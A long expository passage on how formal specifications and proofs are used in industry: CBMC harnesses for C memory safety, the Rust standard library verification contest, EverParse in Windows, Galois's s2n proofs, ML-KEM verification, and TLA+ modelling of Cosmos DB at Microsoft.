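An access-control language and a storage index each need their own specification, but almost every program must be memory-safe, meaning that it reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use. A C program breaks this rule when it writes past the end of an array, follows a null pointer or uses memory after freeing it. Because the rule is always the same, a tool can supply most of the checks. People still have to specify which inputs each function may receive, and the question is how much writing that requires.

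### A proof harness for a small copy function

The C function below copies a name of `n` characters into a block of memory with room for `cap` characters, then adds the zero byte that marks the end of a C string.

```c
bool copy_name(char *to, size_t cap, const char *from, size_t n) {
    if (n > cap) return false;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        to[i] = from[i];
    to[n] = '\0';
    return true;
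}
```

The function is supposed to refuse names that don't fit, but its check doesn't count the zero byte. If `n` equals `cap`, the function writes one byte past the end of the block. A tester who tries only a short name and a very long one won't notice the error.

A proof harness is a small program that sets up a function's permitted inputs so that a tool can check the function on all of them:

```c
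void copy_name_harness(void) {
    size_t cap, n;
    __CPROVER_assume(cap <= 8 && n <= 8);

    char *to = malloc(cap);
    char *from = malloc(n);
    __CPROVER_assume(to != NULL && from != NULL);

    if (copy_name(to, cap, from, n))
        assert(n == 0 || to[0] == from[0]);
}
```

This harness is for CBMC, a model checker for C programs. The harness never sets `cap` or `n`, so CBMC lets them take any value. Each `__CPROVER_assume` discards the cases that break its condition. CBMC turns the whole program into a logical formula that has a solution only if some check can fail, and a solver then looks for a solution.

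The only check written by hand is the `assert`, which requires the first character to be copied correctly. CBMC adds the memory checks itself, including one that every access falls inside an allocated block. It reports that `to[n]` can fall outside its block and gives an example, such as `cap = 3` and `n = 3`. If the author changes `>` to `>=`, CBMC proves the function safe for all 81 combinations of the two sizes, whatever characters the name contains.

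The harness limits the proof to inputs of at most eight characters because CBMC has to unroll each loop a fixed number of times. With the right option, CBMC reports a failure if a loop could run longer than that, but it can't detect failures on inputs that the harness excludes. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), such harnesses detected 74% of the known defects that researchers had reintroduced into four embedded operating systems. Raising the bounds exposed another 9%.

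Suppose the person writing the harness believes that callers always leave room for the zero byte, and adds `__CPROVER_assume(n < cap)`. This removes 45 of the 81 combinations, including all nine in which the original function fails, so CBMC reports success despite the bug. If a real caller ever passes a name exactly as long as the block, the program will corrupt memory despite the proof. CBMC can't check whether the assumption is reasonable, because that depends on the callers, which aren't part of the harness. Harnesses can also contain assumptions that nobody wrote down. In this one, `malloc` returns separate blocks, so CBMC never checks a copy in which the source and destination overlap.

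### Three people and 171 functions

*Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon used CBMC on AWS C Common, an open-source library of basic data structures that many of AWS's other C libraries depend on. In 2019 one full-time verification engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 functions in 24 weeks, or about two working days per function, including time spent fixing bugs. These functions received 98% of the calls that AWS's encryption library made to AWS C Common. The other 2% used concurrent features that the tools couldn't handle.

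Cryptographic code often has a published standard to follow, but the developers of AWS C Common mostly hadn't written down their rules for a valid list or buffer. The verification team worked out these rules with one data type at a time. They began with the simplest condition they could think of, usually that the data was correctly allocated, and refined it until the developers accepted it and the existing tests passed.

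The developers ended up with four conditions for a valid list stored in an array. The total size of the items must fit in a machine integer, the list must have at least that much memory, its pointer must point to that memory, and an item can't have size zero. The developers argued for some time about lists with no memory. Some thought the pointer's value was irrelevant, while others insisted that it must be null. Defining a valid list in a single function helped them settle the matter.

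Every harness for a list could then reuse that function. The average harness was 20 lines and followed a fixed pattern of creating the data, assuming the preconditions, calling the function and checking the results. The harnesses came to about 3,500 lines, with another 1,400 lines of shared helper code. Most of the hard thinking was therefore about data types rather than individual functions.

The time per function varies widely between projects. *Unlocking the Power of Environment Assumptions for Unit Proofs* (2024) reports that two engineers produced 27 proofs in 30 weeks for Firecracker, AWS's program for running virtual machines. Each proof therefore took about eleven working days of one engineer's time. The researchers in the embedded-systems experiment averaged 87 minutes on each of their 73 harnesses. They had a systematic method and small functions, and they probably didn't have to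 negotiate each rule with a development team.

The AWS C Common team found 83 issues: 57 involving null pointers, 11 functional errors, 10 integer overflows and 5 other memory errors. Chong and colleagues rated only two as high severity and 50 as low. One of the overflows occurred when the library calculated how much memory a new list needed. On a 32-bit machine, a list of 2<sup>30</sup> items, each 64 bytes long, needs more bytes than the machine's integers can represent, so the calculation wraps round to a much smaller number. The list then gets too little memory for even one item.

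### How developers came to write harnesses

Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* explains that developers usually lack the time to write specifications, and verification teams usually don't know the code. Amazon's specialists therefore tried to make the proofs look like ordinary development work. They wrote specifications in C, kept the harnesses in the library's repository and asked the developers to review them. The proofs ran automatically on every proposed change, and a typical proof took 88 seconds.

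When the specialists found a bug, they sent a patch and a proof that it worked instead of a bug report. The developers accepted all 24 sets of changes and merged half the fixes within five days of the report. Two members of the verification team became the third and fifth most active contributors to the library.

The specialists also put each function's preconditions and postconditions into the library itself, as assertions that run during tests and in debugging builds. These can catch some assumptions that are too strong. If someone added `n < cap` to `copy_name` as an assertion, any test that passed a name exactly as long as the block would fail. At AWS, such assertions exposed faulty tests in another library that used AWS C Common. The assertions also gave developers an easy way to contribute, and by August 2019 they had added 89 contracts to their own code.

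In 2020 Chong and colleagues didn't yet know who would maintain the proofs after the verification team moved on. In the abstract of a later talk, *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, Tuttle reports that more than 20 developers in three AWS teams had written over 800 memory-safety proofs for more than 18 projects. Tuttle doesn't say how long the developers took to learn the method or how much help they had, but the numbers are good evidence that ordinary developers can write specifications of this kind.

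### Mistakes in the specifications of proved code

Amazon published its harnesses, so outsiders could check them. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting the harnesses for AWS C Common to other tools, including a second model checker, SeaHorn. They found no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications.

One mistake was in the definition of a valid byte buffer. A buffer has a capacity and a length, which is the part in use. The definition required memory only if the length was above zero, so a buffer with a length of zero, a capacity of eight bytes and no memory counted as valid. The harnesses never exposed the mistake because their other assumptions always supplied the memory. In another case, an assertion applied only when a number was both less than `b - 5` and at least `b + 5`, which can't happen, so CBMC never tested it. A third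 harness replaced the code that deletes an entry from a hash table with a simplified version that didn't reduce the count of entries.

Amazon's team had used code review and coverage reports to catch such mistakes. Coverage would help with `copy_name`, because the assumption `n < cap` means `return false` never runs. But coverage had missed the impossible condition, possibly for years, until Priya and colleagues found it with a tool that checks whether each assertion is reachable. Their report to AWS prompted a large review of the existing harnesses, which turned up many similar mistakes.

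The claim that developers already know the language also needs qualifying, because a developer can read a harness easily and still misunderstand what it covers. The harness above leaves `cap` and `n` unset. CBMC treats them as able to hold any value, but standard C does not define their values. Priya and colleagues had to make such choices explicit before their other tools could use the harnesses.

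### The contest to verify Rust's standard library

Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. For operations that the compiler can't check, programmers use code marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for it themselves. The Rust standard library has about 34,000 functions, of which roughly 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 use unsafe code internally. Its developers usually record the safety conditions in comments. A contract turns such a comment into something that a tool can check:

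```rust
#[kani::requires(index < 4)]
unsafe fn get_fast(items: [u8; 4], index: usize) -> u8 {
    *items.as_ptr().add(index)
}
```

The first line is for Kani, a model checker that Amazon developed and that uses CBMC. This line allows only indexes inside the array. When Kani checks a function that calls this one, it also checks that the caller meets the condition.

In November 2024 AWS and the Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, started a public contest to verify Rust's standard library. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The organisers publish challenges, each with a target, permitted assumptions, success criteria and usually a cash reward. Anyone can submit a solution. One challenge concerned `transmute`, which reinterprets the bytes of one type as another. Contestants had to write contracts for at least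 35 of 47 listed functions and, with a few exceptions, verify the code behind them. One of the 47 was documented only with a note that "all the usual caveats" of `transmute` applied, so contestants had to work out what those were.

The contest's rules, *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, require at least two members of a review committee to approve each solution. The proofs run automatically, so the reviewers concentrate on the contracts. They check that each contract includes the safety conditions in the documentation, and that any additional conditions don't restrict the inputs too much. Comparing a contract with the documentation can't reveal errors in the documented conditions, and the contest did find incorrect safety comments.

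### What automatic harnesses left for people

In the first sixteen months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of them with contracts, and more than 50 proofs in another tool, VeriFast. But around October 2025 the number of new contracts levelled off, with most of the library still unverified. Amazon's Kani team responded with Autoharness, which generates a harness for each suitable function and calls the function with every possible input. It generated 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed:

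| Kind of function | Passed with a contract | Passed without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 184 | 622 | 806 |
| Safe, but using unsafe code directly | 44 | 926 | 970 |
| Other safe functions | 67 | 10,127 | 10,194 |
| All | 295 | 11,675 | 11,970 |

About 98% of the functions that passed did so without anyone having to write anything specific to them, partly because many functions have no special requirements. Le Blanc and Lam (2025) completed the `transmute` challenge and describe their work in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort*. Of the functions they examined that call `transmute` directly, 67% were trivially safe, with no conditions to specify.

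The remaining functions need more work. Without its contract, `get_fast` would fail, because Autoharness would try indexes outside the array. The tool must also be given the rules for each data type, as in C. A `Duration`, for example, stores nanoseconds in a field that must stay below one billion, and unless someone specifies this, Autoharness tries impossible durations. Autoharness doesn't write contracts, so the 295 functions in the table's first column also relied on contracts from another source. Cook and colleagues have tried using AI to turn safety comments into contracts, but people have to review the results, and the accuracy of these contracts has not yet been measured.

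Some of the 622 unsafe functions that passed without a contract may be safe however anyone calls them. Others may have requirements that Kani doesn't check, such as the rules about when two pointers may refer to the same memory. Telling them apart requires further analysis or a human reviewer.

Some safety conditions are also hard to write as contracts. One function requires a pointer that a specific other function produced earlier, and checking the pointer's current value can't show where it came from. In other cases, creating a misaligned reference is itself an error in Rust, so a check after the function returns comes too late. Autoharness also skipped 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they work with many types of data and the tool can't choose one.

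The contest had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities by the time of the 2026 paper. Its organisers see this as evidence that the library's existing tests work well. Le Blanc and Lam suggest another explanation, that people who set out to prove code correct may be less likely to notice bugs. The work did reveal errors in documentation, missing `unsafe` labels and wrong results from some vector instructions, though contestants found the wrong results through random testing rather than proof. Contracts that cover more than memory safety may expose more bugs. *Kani* (2026) reports that such contracts uncovered six previously unknown bugs in industrial Rust projects.

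### Paid staff and outside contributors

By March 2026 at least 21 people from outside Amazon had contributed to the contest. By Le Blanc and Lam's count, outsiders had solved nine of the 27 challenges as of October 2025. Three of the solutions came from four-person teams at Carnegie Mellon University, and two from Bart Jacobs of KU Leuven, one of the developers of VeriFast. Rewards ranged from $5,000 to $25,000, but the organisers had not yet set the reward for five of the nine solved challenges, so money was probably not the only motive. Fifteen challenges had attracted no substantial attempt, including both worth $25,000. Many of the fifteen required proofs for data of any size, which are hard to produce with Kani.

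Outsiders contributed skills that Amazon would have found difficult to hire for a single task. Jacobs's proof of the library's linked list covers lists of any length, and he verified 19 functions directly. Such a proof also requires people to write much more. The contract for one short function that adds an item takes about a dozen lines, in a notation for memory ownership that most Rust programmers have never used. Outsiders had proposed six of the seven tools then approved or under review, but only three of the 27 challenges.

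The contest still depended heavily on Amazon's staff, who had written the other 24 challenges and did almost all the reviewing. One of them, Michael Tautschnig, had reviewed 231 sets of changes. Cook and colleagues don't divide the 725 handwritten harnesses between staff and outsiders or report the hours either group spent, so nobody can calculate which group's work took less effort. As a rough comparison, three people verified 171 functions in AWS C Common in under six months, with its developers available to answer questions and agree on rules.

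Cook and colleagues say they badly underestimated how long coordination would take. Legal agreements with other institutions took months. Newcomers needed worked examples and tasks of varying difficulty as well as rewards. Adding contracts to the Rust compiler required support from several groups of volunteers and tool developers, and even technically simple changes stalled if the organisers had not consulted these groups early.

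Maintenance is the largest remaining difficulty. The contracts are in a separate copy of the library, which the organisers have to update to match the official version, which changes every six weeks. The Rust Project has accepted a plan, *Instrument the Rust standard library with safety contracts*, to move them into the official library. The two people responsible for it, Tautschnig and Celina Val, both worked at AWS. Until they finish, a Rust developer who changes a function does not have to update its contract.

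## Specifications taken from published standards: cryptography and message parsers

The developers of AWS C Common had to agree on their rules before anyone could specify them. For cryptography and network protocols, a standards body has usually already published the rules in prose. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cryptographic algorithms, and the Internet Engineering Task Force defines internet protocols. The person who writes the formal specification mainly translates this prose, but often has to answer questions that it leaves open.

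### Translating a length field

Suppose a standard contains this sentence: "The message consists of a one-byte length followed by a list of two-byte port numbers." In 3D, a Microsoft language for describing message formats, an engineer could write:

```
typedef struct _PORT_LIST {
  UINT8    Length;
  UINT16BE Ports[:byte-size Length];
} PORT_LIST;
```

`UINT8` is a one-byte number, and `UINT16BE` is a two-byte number with the more significant byte first. The square brackets mean the list takes up exactly `Length` bytes. The tool EverParse turns the definition into C code that accepts a message only if the message matches the definition.

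The English sentence doesn't specify what the length counts. Suppose the message is `04 00 50 01 BB`, with each byte written in hexadecimal:

| What the length counts | Bytes expected in the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in the list | 4 | Accepted, with ports 80 and 443 |
| Ports in the list | 8 | Rejected, because only 4 bytes follow |
| Bytes in the whole message | 3 | Rejected, because 3 bytes can't hold a whole number of ports |

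The sentence also doesn't specify the byte order. If the less significant byte comes first, the same message lists ports 20480 and 47873. The engineer has to settle both questions to write the definition, but EverParse can't check whether the answers match the standard's intended meaning. A wrong answer may go unnoticed for a while. If the sender counts ports and writes `02`, a receiver that counts bytes reads port 80 and treats the other two bytes as the start of the next field.

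Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, translate the header of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Its length field, Data Offset, counts units of four bytes from the start of the header, so a value of 6 means that the data begins at byte 24. The fixed part of the header takes 20 bytes, leaving 4 for optional settings. A value of 4 would leave minus 4 bytes, which unsigned arithmetic turns into a very large number. 3D rejects any definition that allows this, so the author has to add the condition that Data Offset times four is at least 20. The standard's diagram is slightly wrong because it draws the variable-length options as a fixed-size field. In 2019, Linux's developers added a missing bounds check to their code for TCP options, in a file that had been in the kernel for about twenty years.

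### Galois and Amazon's s2n

s2n is Amazon's open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It has 6,000 lines of code, compared with 70,000 for the TLS code in the widely used OpenSSL library, according to *Verifying Amazon's s2n Library* by Joey Dodds of Galois. Amazon hired Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, to prove s2n correct. Galois's engineers wrote the specifications in Cryptol, a language designed for cryptographic algorithms. They knew the proof tools but had to learn the algorithms and s2n's code, unlike Amazon's TLA+ users, who knew their systems but had to learn the language.

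Galois prefers to verify only the parts of a system where proof will have the most impact, according to *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022). In s2n it started with a random number generator and HMAC, which lets the recipient of a message check that it came from someone with a shared key and that nobody altered it. NIST defines HMAC in one line, and the Cryptol version, slightly simplified here, is almost the same:

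```
Standard:  H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text))
Cryptol:   hash ((key ^ opad) # hash ((key ^ ipad) # text))
```

`H` is a hash function, which reduces any text to a short fingerprint, and `opad` and `ipad` are fixed constants. `⊕` and `^` combine two values bit by bit, and `‖` and `#` join them end to end.

The standard treats the text as a single block, but network software receives it in pieces. The C code therefore has one function to start the calculation, one to add a piece and one to finish. NIST's formula doesn't mention these functions, so Galois needed a second, more detailed specification. Its engineers showed that the two specifications agree by combining three facts:

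- Adding an empty piece changes nothing.
- Adding the whole text as one piece gives the result that the standard defines.
- Adding two pieces in turn has the same effect as joining them first and adding the result.

Any way of dividing the text therefore gives the right answer. Galois then used its Software Analysis Workbench (SAW) to compare the C code with the detailed specification. SAW can only check one message size at a time, so the engineers chose six sizes, three key lengths and six hash functions, enough to reach every branch in the code. Like CBMC's proofs, these checks cover every message of the chosen sizes but not messages of other sizes. They also assume that the hash functions are correct. According to Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, people could now reason about 3 lines of Cryptol instead of 103 lines of C.

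The engineers also proved that nobody without the key can feasibly tell the output of their Cryptol definition from random bits, which is the security property cryptographers want from HMAC. They reused most of this proof from earlier academic work, which they could do because HMAC is a public standard that others had already studied.

For the handshake, in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection, Galois's engineers translated three internet standards into Cryptol by hand. They copied the relevant passages into the Cryptol file so that a reviewer could compare the two. Since s2n supports only part of TLS, they proved that the standards allow every sequence of messages it can produce. The specification covers the order and type of messages but not their contents, and the engineers assumed that the standards are secure. During this work, they found missing branches in s2n's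 handshake code, which Amazon promptly fixed.

Verifying HMAC and the random number generator took about three months each. The handshake took eight, partly because Galois had to extend its tools. These figures include learning the C code, writing the specifications and proofs, and adding the checks to Amazon's build system.

From November 2016 the proofs ran automatically on every proposed change to s2n. By the time the team reported its results, they had run 956 times and needed manual repair only three times, always before code review was finished. Many of those runs involved changes to other parts of s2n, so the figure may overstate how reliably the proofs survive changes. Even so, they needed repair far less often than the proofs for IAM's new authorization engine, where most changes broke at least one proof. Galois had designed the s2n proofs to depend on what a function computes and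 largely ignore how it does so. An engineer could rewrite the body of a function, or add an unrelated field to a data structure, without changing the specification. *Formal Methods at Scale*, by Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, describes this resilience as a requirement for adoption that takes careful design at the start. The team also ran the proofs on deliberately broken versions of s2n to check that they failed when they should.

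### EverParse in the Windows kernel

Amazon kept its handwritten C and had Galois prove it correct. Microsoft's EverParse instead generates the C from a specification, along with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages the specification describes. EverParse grew out of Project Everest, which began at Microsoft Research in 2016 and aimed to produce verified software for secure web connections.

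EverParse's main use in Windows is in Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines. A virtual machine may belong to an attacker, and code in the host computer's kernel has to read the network messages it sends. According to a retrospective by Project Everest (2025), Barry Bond, an engineer on the research team, noticed in 2018 that EverParse could protect this code. A Microsoft security team then used past vulnerabilities to choose where to start.

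The researchers built the generator and its proofs. They designed 3D with the Windows networking engineers so that it would suit C programmers. The product team also required a proof that the generated code never reads the same byte twice, because a virtual machine can alter a message in shared memory while the host is checking it. A team independent of both groups did the security review. The 2022 paper has ten authors, five of whom worked at Microsoft Research or were interns there. The other five worked elsewhere in Microsoft. Neither account identifies who wrote most of the 3D specifications.

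Some of Hyper-V's message formats were proprietary and had a long history, with little documentation beyond the existing code, so the team could not simply translate a published standard. They had to recover the rules by reading and testing that code, which Project Everest calls "specification archaeology". They also had to decide which existing behaviour to keep. For example, one format allowed unused bytes between a header and its contents. Microsoft decided that this was wasteful in messages where speed mattered, so the specification requires the contents to start at byte 12. The team compared the old and new parsers extensively to avoid breaking working systems.

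The specifications are several times shorter than the code that EverParse generates from them:

| Format | Lines of 3D | Lines of generated C, with headers |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-V virtual switch, four protocols | 5,026 | 23,450 |
| TCP | 279 | 1,750 |
| IPv4 | 78 | 617 |
| UDP | 27 | 188 |

EverParse takes 82 seconds to process all the virtual switch specifications. Microsoft allowed the new parsers to add at most 2% to the processing time per byte. The parsers stayed within this limit and were sometimes slightly faster than the old code, which had made extra copies of the data.

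Swamy and colleagues don't report the hours spent or the number of bugs found, and Microsoft kept the details of the security review confidential. Testers fed the parsers large numbers of malformed messages without finding a bug. Several of their testing tools stopped being useful because the parsers rejected everything the tools produced before it reached the code behind the parsers, so the team began using the 3D specifications to help the tools generate valid messages. The head of the networking team said that EverParse had let them meet deadlines they would otherwise have missed, though no measurements support this judgement.

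The evidence about maintenance is better. By 2025 the generated code had run in production for five years without incident, and nobody had patched it by hand. Engineers change the 3D file and regenerate the C, using tools that Microsoft has added to every Windows developer's build system. When they reorganised the specifications, they could prove that the meaning had not changed.

### One post-quantum standard, three companies

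In 2024 NIST published a standard called ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way that should resist attack by quantum computers. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have each verified an implementation of it:

| Company | Who wrote the specifications | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI agents helped to draft them, and people reviewed them | Rust code computes what the standard defines |
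| Amazon | Amazon's cryptography and verification staff, with outside open-source developers | C code is free of memory errors and arithmetic overflow; assembly code computes the right results |
| Apple | Its security and verification teams, by hand | C and assembly code compute what the standard defines |

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) describes proofs for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, a family of hash functions. SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows, and test versions of Windows use the verified code. The Lean specification follows the standard's text as closely as possible. Where NIST describes three nested loops over 256 numbers, the Lean version has the same three, so a cryptographer can compare the two line by line. The team also runs the specification on official test examples and proves mathematical facts about it.

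Product engineers write ordinary Rust, a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean, and verification engineers state what each function must compute. AI agents write many of the proofs, which Lean checks. A web page shows developers what the team has proved about each function and under which assumptions, so they can point out requirements that are too weak. Microsoft says the agents greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, but gives no figures.

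Amazon's version, mlkem-native, is an open-source project whose lead maintainers include Matthias Kannwischer of zeroRISC. Its specifications include many rules that NIST's standard doesn't contain. The standard defines arithmetic in which every result is reduced to a number from 0 to 3,328. Reducing after every step would be too slow, so the code lets numbers grow and reduces them later. It stores them in 16-bit integers, which can hold values up to 32,767, so it can add nine numbers of the maximum size (29,952), but a tenth would cause an overflow. Each C function therefore has a contract that gives the range of its inputs and outputs, and CBMC checks that the ranges are compatible. Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* explains that ordinary tests can easily miss such overflows because typical values are much smaller than the worst case.

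Specialists prove that the fastest parts, which are in assembly language, compute the right results. John Harrison, who maintains the proof assistant they use, wrote most of the proofs for ARM processors. In May 2026 Amazon Web Services (2026) counted 191 CBMC proofs of C code and 36 proofs of assembly code for ML-KEM. But Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, says that only some of the C proofs cover correct results as well as safety. Amazon's evidence that the whole program follows the standard is therefore weaker than Microsoft's. The project publishes a list of such gaps, including the connection between the C and assembly proofs, which people must check by hand. The new code runs at least twice as fast as the reference version it replaced.

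Apple described its work in *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto*, published in May 2026. Apple translated ML-KEM and a related signature standard, ML-DSA, into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, and Galois built a tool to connect Isabelle with Cryptol. The proofs took more than 50,000 steps. They revealed that an early version of the ML-DSA code lacked a step, which in rare cases would have produced wrong results without failing any existing test.

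People who translate a detailed standard into a formal specification still make mistakes. In a public dispute with the verification company Cryspen, Symbolic Software (2026) reported that the formal specification of one ML-KEM operation in Cryspen's library was wrong.

### How much other software has these advantages

These projects had stable requirements, and a specification that stays valid for twenty years can justify months of specialist work. NIST has revised HMAC only once since 2002, and the revision didn't change what the algorithm computes. ShardStore's engineers, by comparison, were releasing changes every week.

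The work also benefits many users. Apple's library runs on more than 2.5 billion devices, and Kostic reports that other open-source cryptographic projects have adopted Amazon's ML-KEM code as their default. A single error could expose private messages or let an attacker take over a host computer, so companies are willing to pay for proof. Project Everest's developers say that programmers already accept that they shouldn't write their own cryptography, which makes verified replacements easier to promote.

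*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* points out that cryptographic algorithms have clear specifications and few dependencies, although the fastest versions are extremely complicated. Project Everest also had a clear standard to work from, but it had the larger goal of a machine-checked proof that its TLS handshake was secure. It started with about 25 people at varying levels of involvement, and nine years later it still had no complete proof. Galois finished its handshake proof in eight months because it set out to prove much less.

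The standard itself may also be wrong. While the IETF was drafting TLS 1.3, Everest's researchers and others found that an attacker could trick two computers into using an older, weaker version of the protocol. The IETF fixed this before publishing the standard. Formal work was especially valuable at that stage because the rules were still easy to change.

Most programs contain some code that implements a published standard, such as code for encryption, network messages and common file formats. Much of this code is in shared libraries, so a few specialists can verify it for everyone. The rest of a typical business program follows rules that one company made for itself. An online shop's refund policy, for example, affects only that shop and may change several times a year, and staff can usually correct errors afterwards. No standards body has written the policy down, so the shop's staff would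 have to decide what it should be before anyone could specify it.

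## TLA+ at Microsoft: Cosmos DB, the Confidential Consortium Framework and training

Engineers on Microsoft's cloud services often had no published standard to translate, because their own teams had invented the protocols. Some specified these protocols in TLA+. Although Lamport was on Microsoft's research staff for many years, he describes the use of TLA+ there as sporadic from about 2004 and says it increased only from about 2015, especially in Azure, the company's cloud service.

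Chuck Thacker and an intern had an early success with TLA+ during work on the Xbox 360 games console. They modelled the protocol that keeps the console's memory consistent and found a very subtle bug that would have deadlocked the chips after about four hours of use. IBM, which supplied the chips, first replied that the bug couldn't happen, but a couple of weeks later accepted that it was real and that IBM's own tests would have missed it.

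The later Azure accounts resemble Amazon's. One team had carefully reviewed a lock-free data structure and stress-tested it for days. When the engineers then modelled it just to practise PlusCal, TLC found a safety violation. In *Using TLA⁺ at Work*, an engineer on Azure's DNS service describes an optimisation he had tried to add, which had a bug that took 12 steps to appear. Sharma, in *Building Hyperscale IoT Services With TLA+*, reports a "massive reduction" in problems after release, but the talk's abstract gives no figures. All these accounts come from people who were pleased with the results.

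### A two-day class for engineers

By 2023 Microsoft was offering its engineers a free two-day class in TLA+. Markus Kuppe of Microsoft Research, who created and taught the class, describes it in a chapter of Dubois and San Pietro's *Formal Methods Teaching* (2023). Students spend most of the two days modelling one algorithm, which detects when a group of machines has finished a shared task. The machines form a ring, and a leader sends a token round it. Each machine passes the token on once it is idle. The token's return doesn't prove that every machine has finished, because a machine may receive a message and start work again after passing the token on. The algorithm therefore also counts messages.

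Kuppe makes some mistakes on purpose so that students have to find them. In one exercise, the class joins all the permitted steps with "and" instead of "or". In the lock model, the equivalent error would be to require every step to be both `Expire` and `Take`. No step can satisfy both, so TLC explores only the starting state and reports no violation, which a beginner could easily mistake for success.

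Students make other mistakes without prompting. Every variable in TLA+ is global, so they often let the leader detect the end of the task by looking at every machine's state, which a real leader can't do. Kuppe also warns them about the operator `CHOOSE`, which always picks the same item from a given set. If a student uses it to select who receives a message, TLC never tries the other recipients and may miss bugs. Kuppe used to derive from first principles the fairness conditions needed for liveness properties, but dropped this for lack of time.

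He had taught more than 25 classes to over 300 students, at a rate of about one class a month. Only about half of those who registered came. Most had joined Microsoft recently and attended out of personal interest, whereas many of Amazon's first users had an urgent problem to solve. Some time after the class, 94 of more than 200 students answered a survey:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has what you learned already been useful in your job? | Yes 47, no 47 |
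| How long should the class be? | One day 7, two days 51, three or more 36 |
| If you left early, why? | Other work 11, too fast 10, not relevant 2, too slow 1 |

The first row doesn't show how many students went on to use TLA+. An engineer could have found the class useful without writing a specification, and Kuppe acknowledges that respondents may not be typical. He reports that junior students saw less value in TLA+, which is difficult to reconcile with his statement that seniority made no difference to who answered "yes" to the first question. He concludes that persuading more engineers to adopt modelling remains a challenge. Amazon's early users needed two to three weeks to get useful results, so a two-day class can probably only introduce the subject.

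### A model of what Cosmos DB promises

Cosmos DB, Microsoft's globally distributed database, keeps copies of data on many servers. Customers choose one of five consistency levels, which determine how out of date the data they read may be. The developers used TLA+ to design algorithms. According to a statement that Lamport published, they found a critical bug while specifying the design for accepting writes in several locations, before anyone had written code.

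Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2022), in *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+*, built a new model for the engineers who use the database. Finn Hackett was a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia and an intern at Microsoft Research, where Kuppe mentored him. Joshua Rowe, a principal engineer on Cosmos DB, supplied knowledge of the product. Hackett and Kuppe drafted a model from the public documentation, then asked Rowe what was wrong with it and corrected it until he had no more corrections and the model produced surprising results that he confirmed were possible.

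One early draft of the specification treated the strictest kind of write as a single indivisible step. Rowe explained that each server starts returning a new value as soon as the value arrives, so someone reading at a weaker consistency level can see a write that isn't finished. The documentation didn't mention this behaviour, so the modellers could hardly have learned it without him. Changing the model and checking it again took two or three days.

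The finished model is 390 lines long, including comments. Hackett and colleagues put the work at two person-months, although Hackett and Kuppe, in *Turning an incident report into a design issue with TLA+*, say that it took three months. The model is short because it leaves out individual servers and the messages between them. It describes the whole database with four variables:

- `log` lists every write that any server holds, in order.
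- `commitIndex` marks how much of the log a majority of servers has copied.
- `readIndex` marks how much of it every server has copied.
- `epoch` counts the failures in which the database may have lost recent writes.

Murat Demirbas, Ailidani Ailijiang and Dharma Shukla wrote earlier TLA+ models of Cosmos DB, which covered more of how the database copies data between regions but left out data loss and the weaker kinds of read. Hackett and colleagues used TLC to check that their model allows all the behaviour the earlier models did, as well as behaviour those models excluded.

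The work also exposed a mistake in the documentation for a level called consistent prefix, and Microsoft rewrote the passage. According to the original documentation, if a client wrote A and then B, nobody would ever read B before A. But suppose there are five servers, and A reaches servers 1, 2 and 3, while B reaches 1, 4 and 5. Each write has reached a majority, so both succeed. If the next read goes to server 5 and the one after that to server 2, the reader sees B and then A.

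The modellers also questioned 13 statements about how consistency depends on the customer's region. Twelve of them promised either consistent prefix or the weakest level, eventual consistency, and the two levels are identical in the model. Microsoft agreed that they are equivalent for single reads and writes, but kept the statements because the levels differ for transactions, which the model doesn't cover.

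### A stale read behind a 28-day outage

The project began with an outage in another Azure service. One part of the service, the dispatcher, saved the details of each job in Cosmos DB and put the job's key in a queue. A worker took the key from the queue and looked up the details. After engineers made the system faster, some workers' lookups found nothing, even though the dispatcher had successfully saved the details.

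The fault mostly affected an uncommon type of request, so the overall error rate hardly changed. It had been in production for 26 days when a customer discovered it. Engineers ended the outage two days later by removing the speed improvements, but nobody had explained why they would cause errors. Microsoft then started a multi-year redesign of the service.

Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2023), in *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+*, used the database model to find the explanation. The service used a level called session consistency, in which each write gives the client a token that records the write's position in the log. Anyone who reads with that token sees the database at least as it was at that position. The dispatcher never passed its token to the worker, so the worker had no such guarantee. The table follows the model's rules for a log that contains only the job's details, at position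 1:

| Servers that have the details | `commitIndex` | `readIndex` | Worker without the token may get | Worker with the token may get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 0 | 0 | The details or "not found" | The details |
| A majority, but not all | 1 | 0 | The details or "not found" | The details |
| All | 1 | 1 | The details | The details |

Without a token, a worker is only guaranteed to see writes up to `readIndex`, so "not found" is a correct answer while `readIndex` is 0. Before the change, the queue was usually slow enough for the database to copy the details to every server before the worker looked for them, as in the last row. In the faster system, the worker often looked earlier, as in the first two rows. The fault therefore predated the improvements, and removing them only made it rare again.

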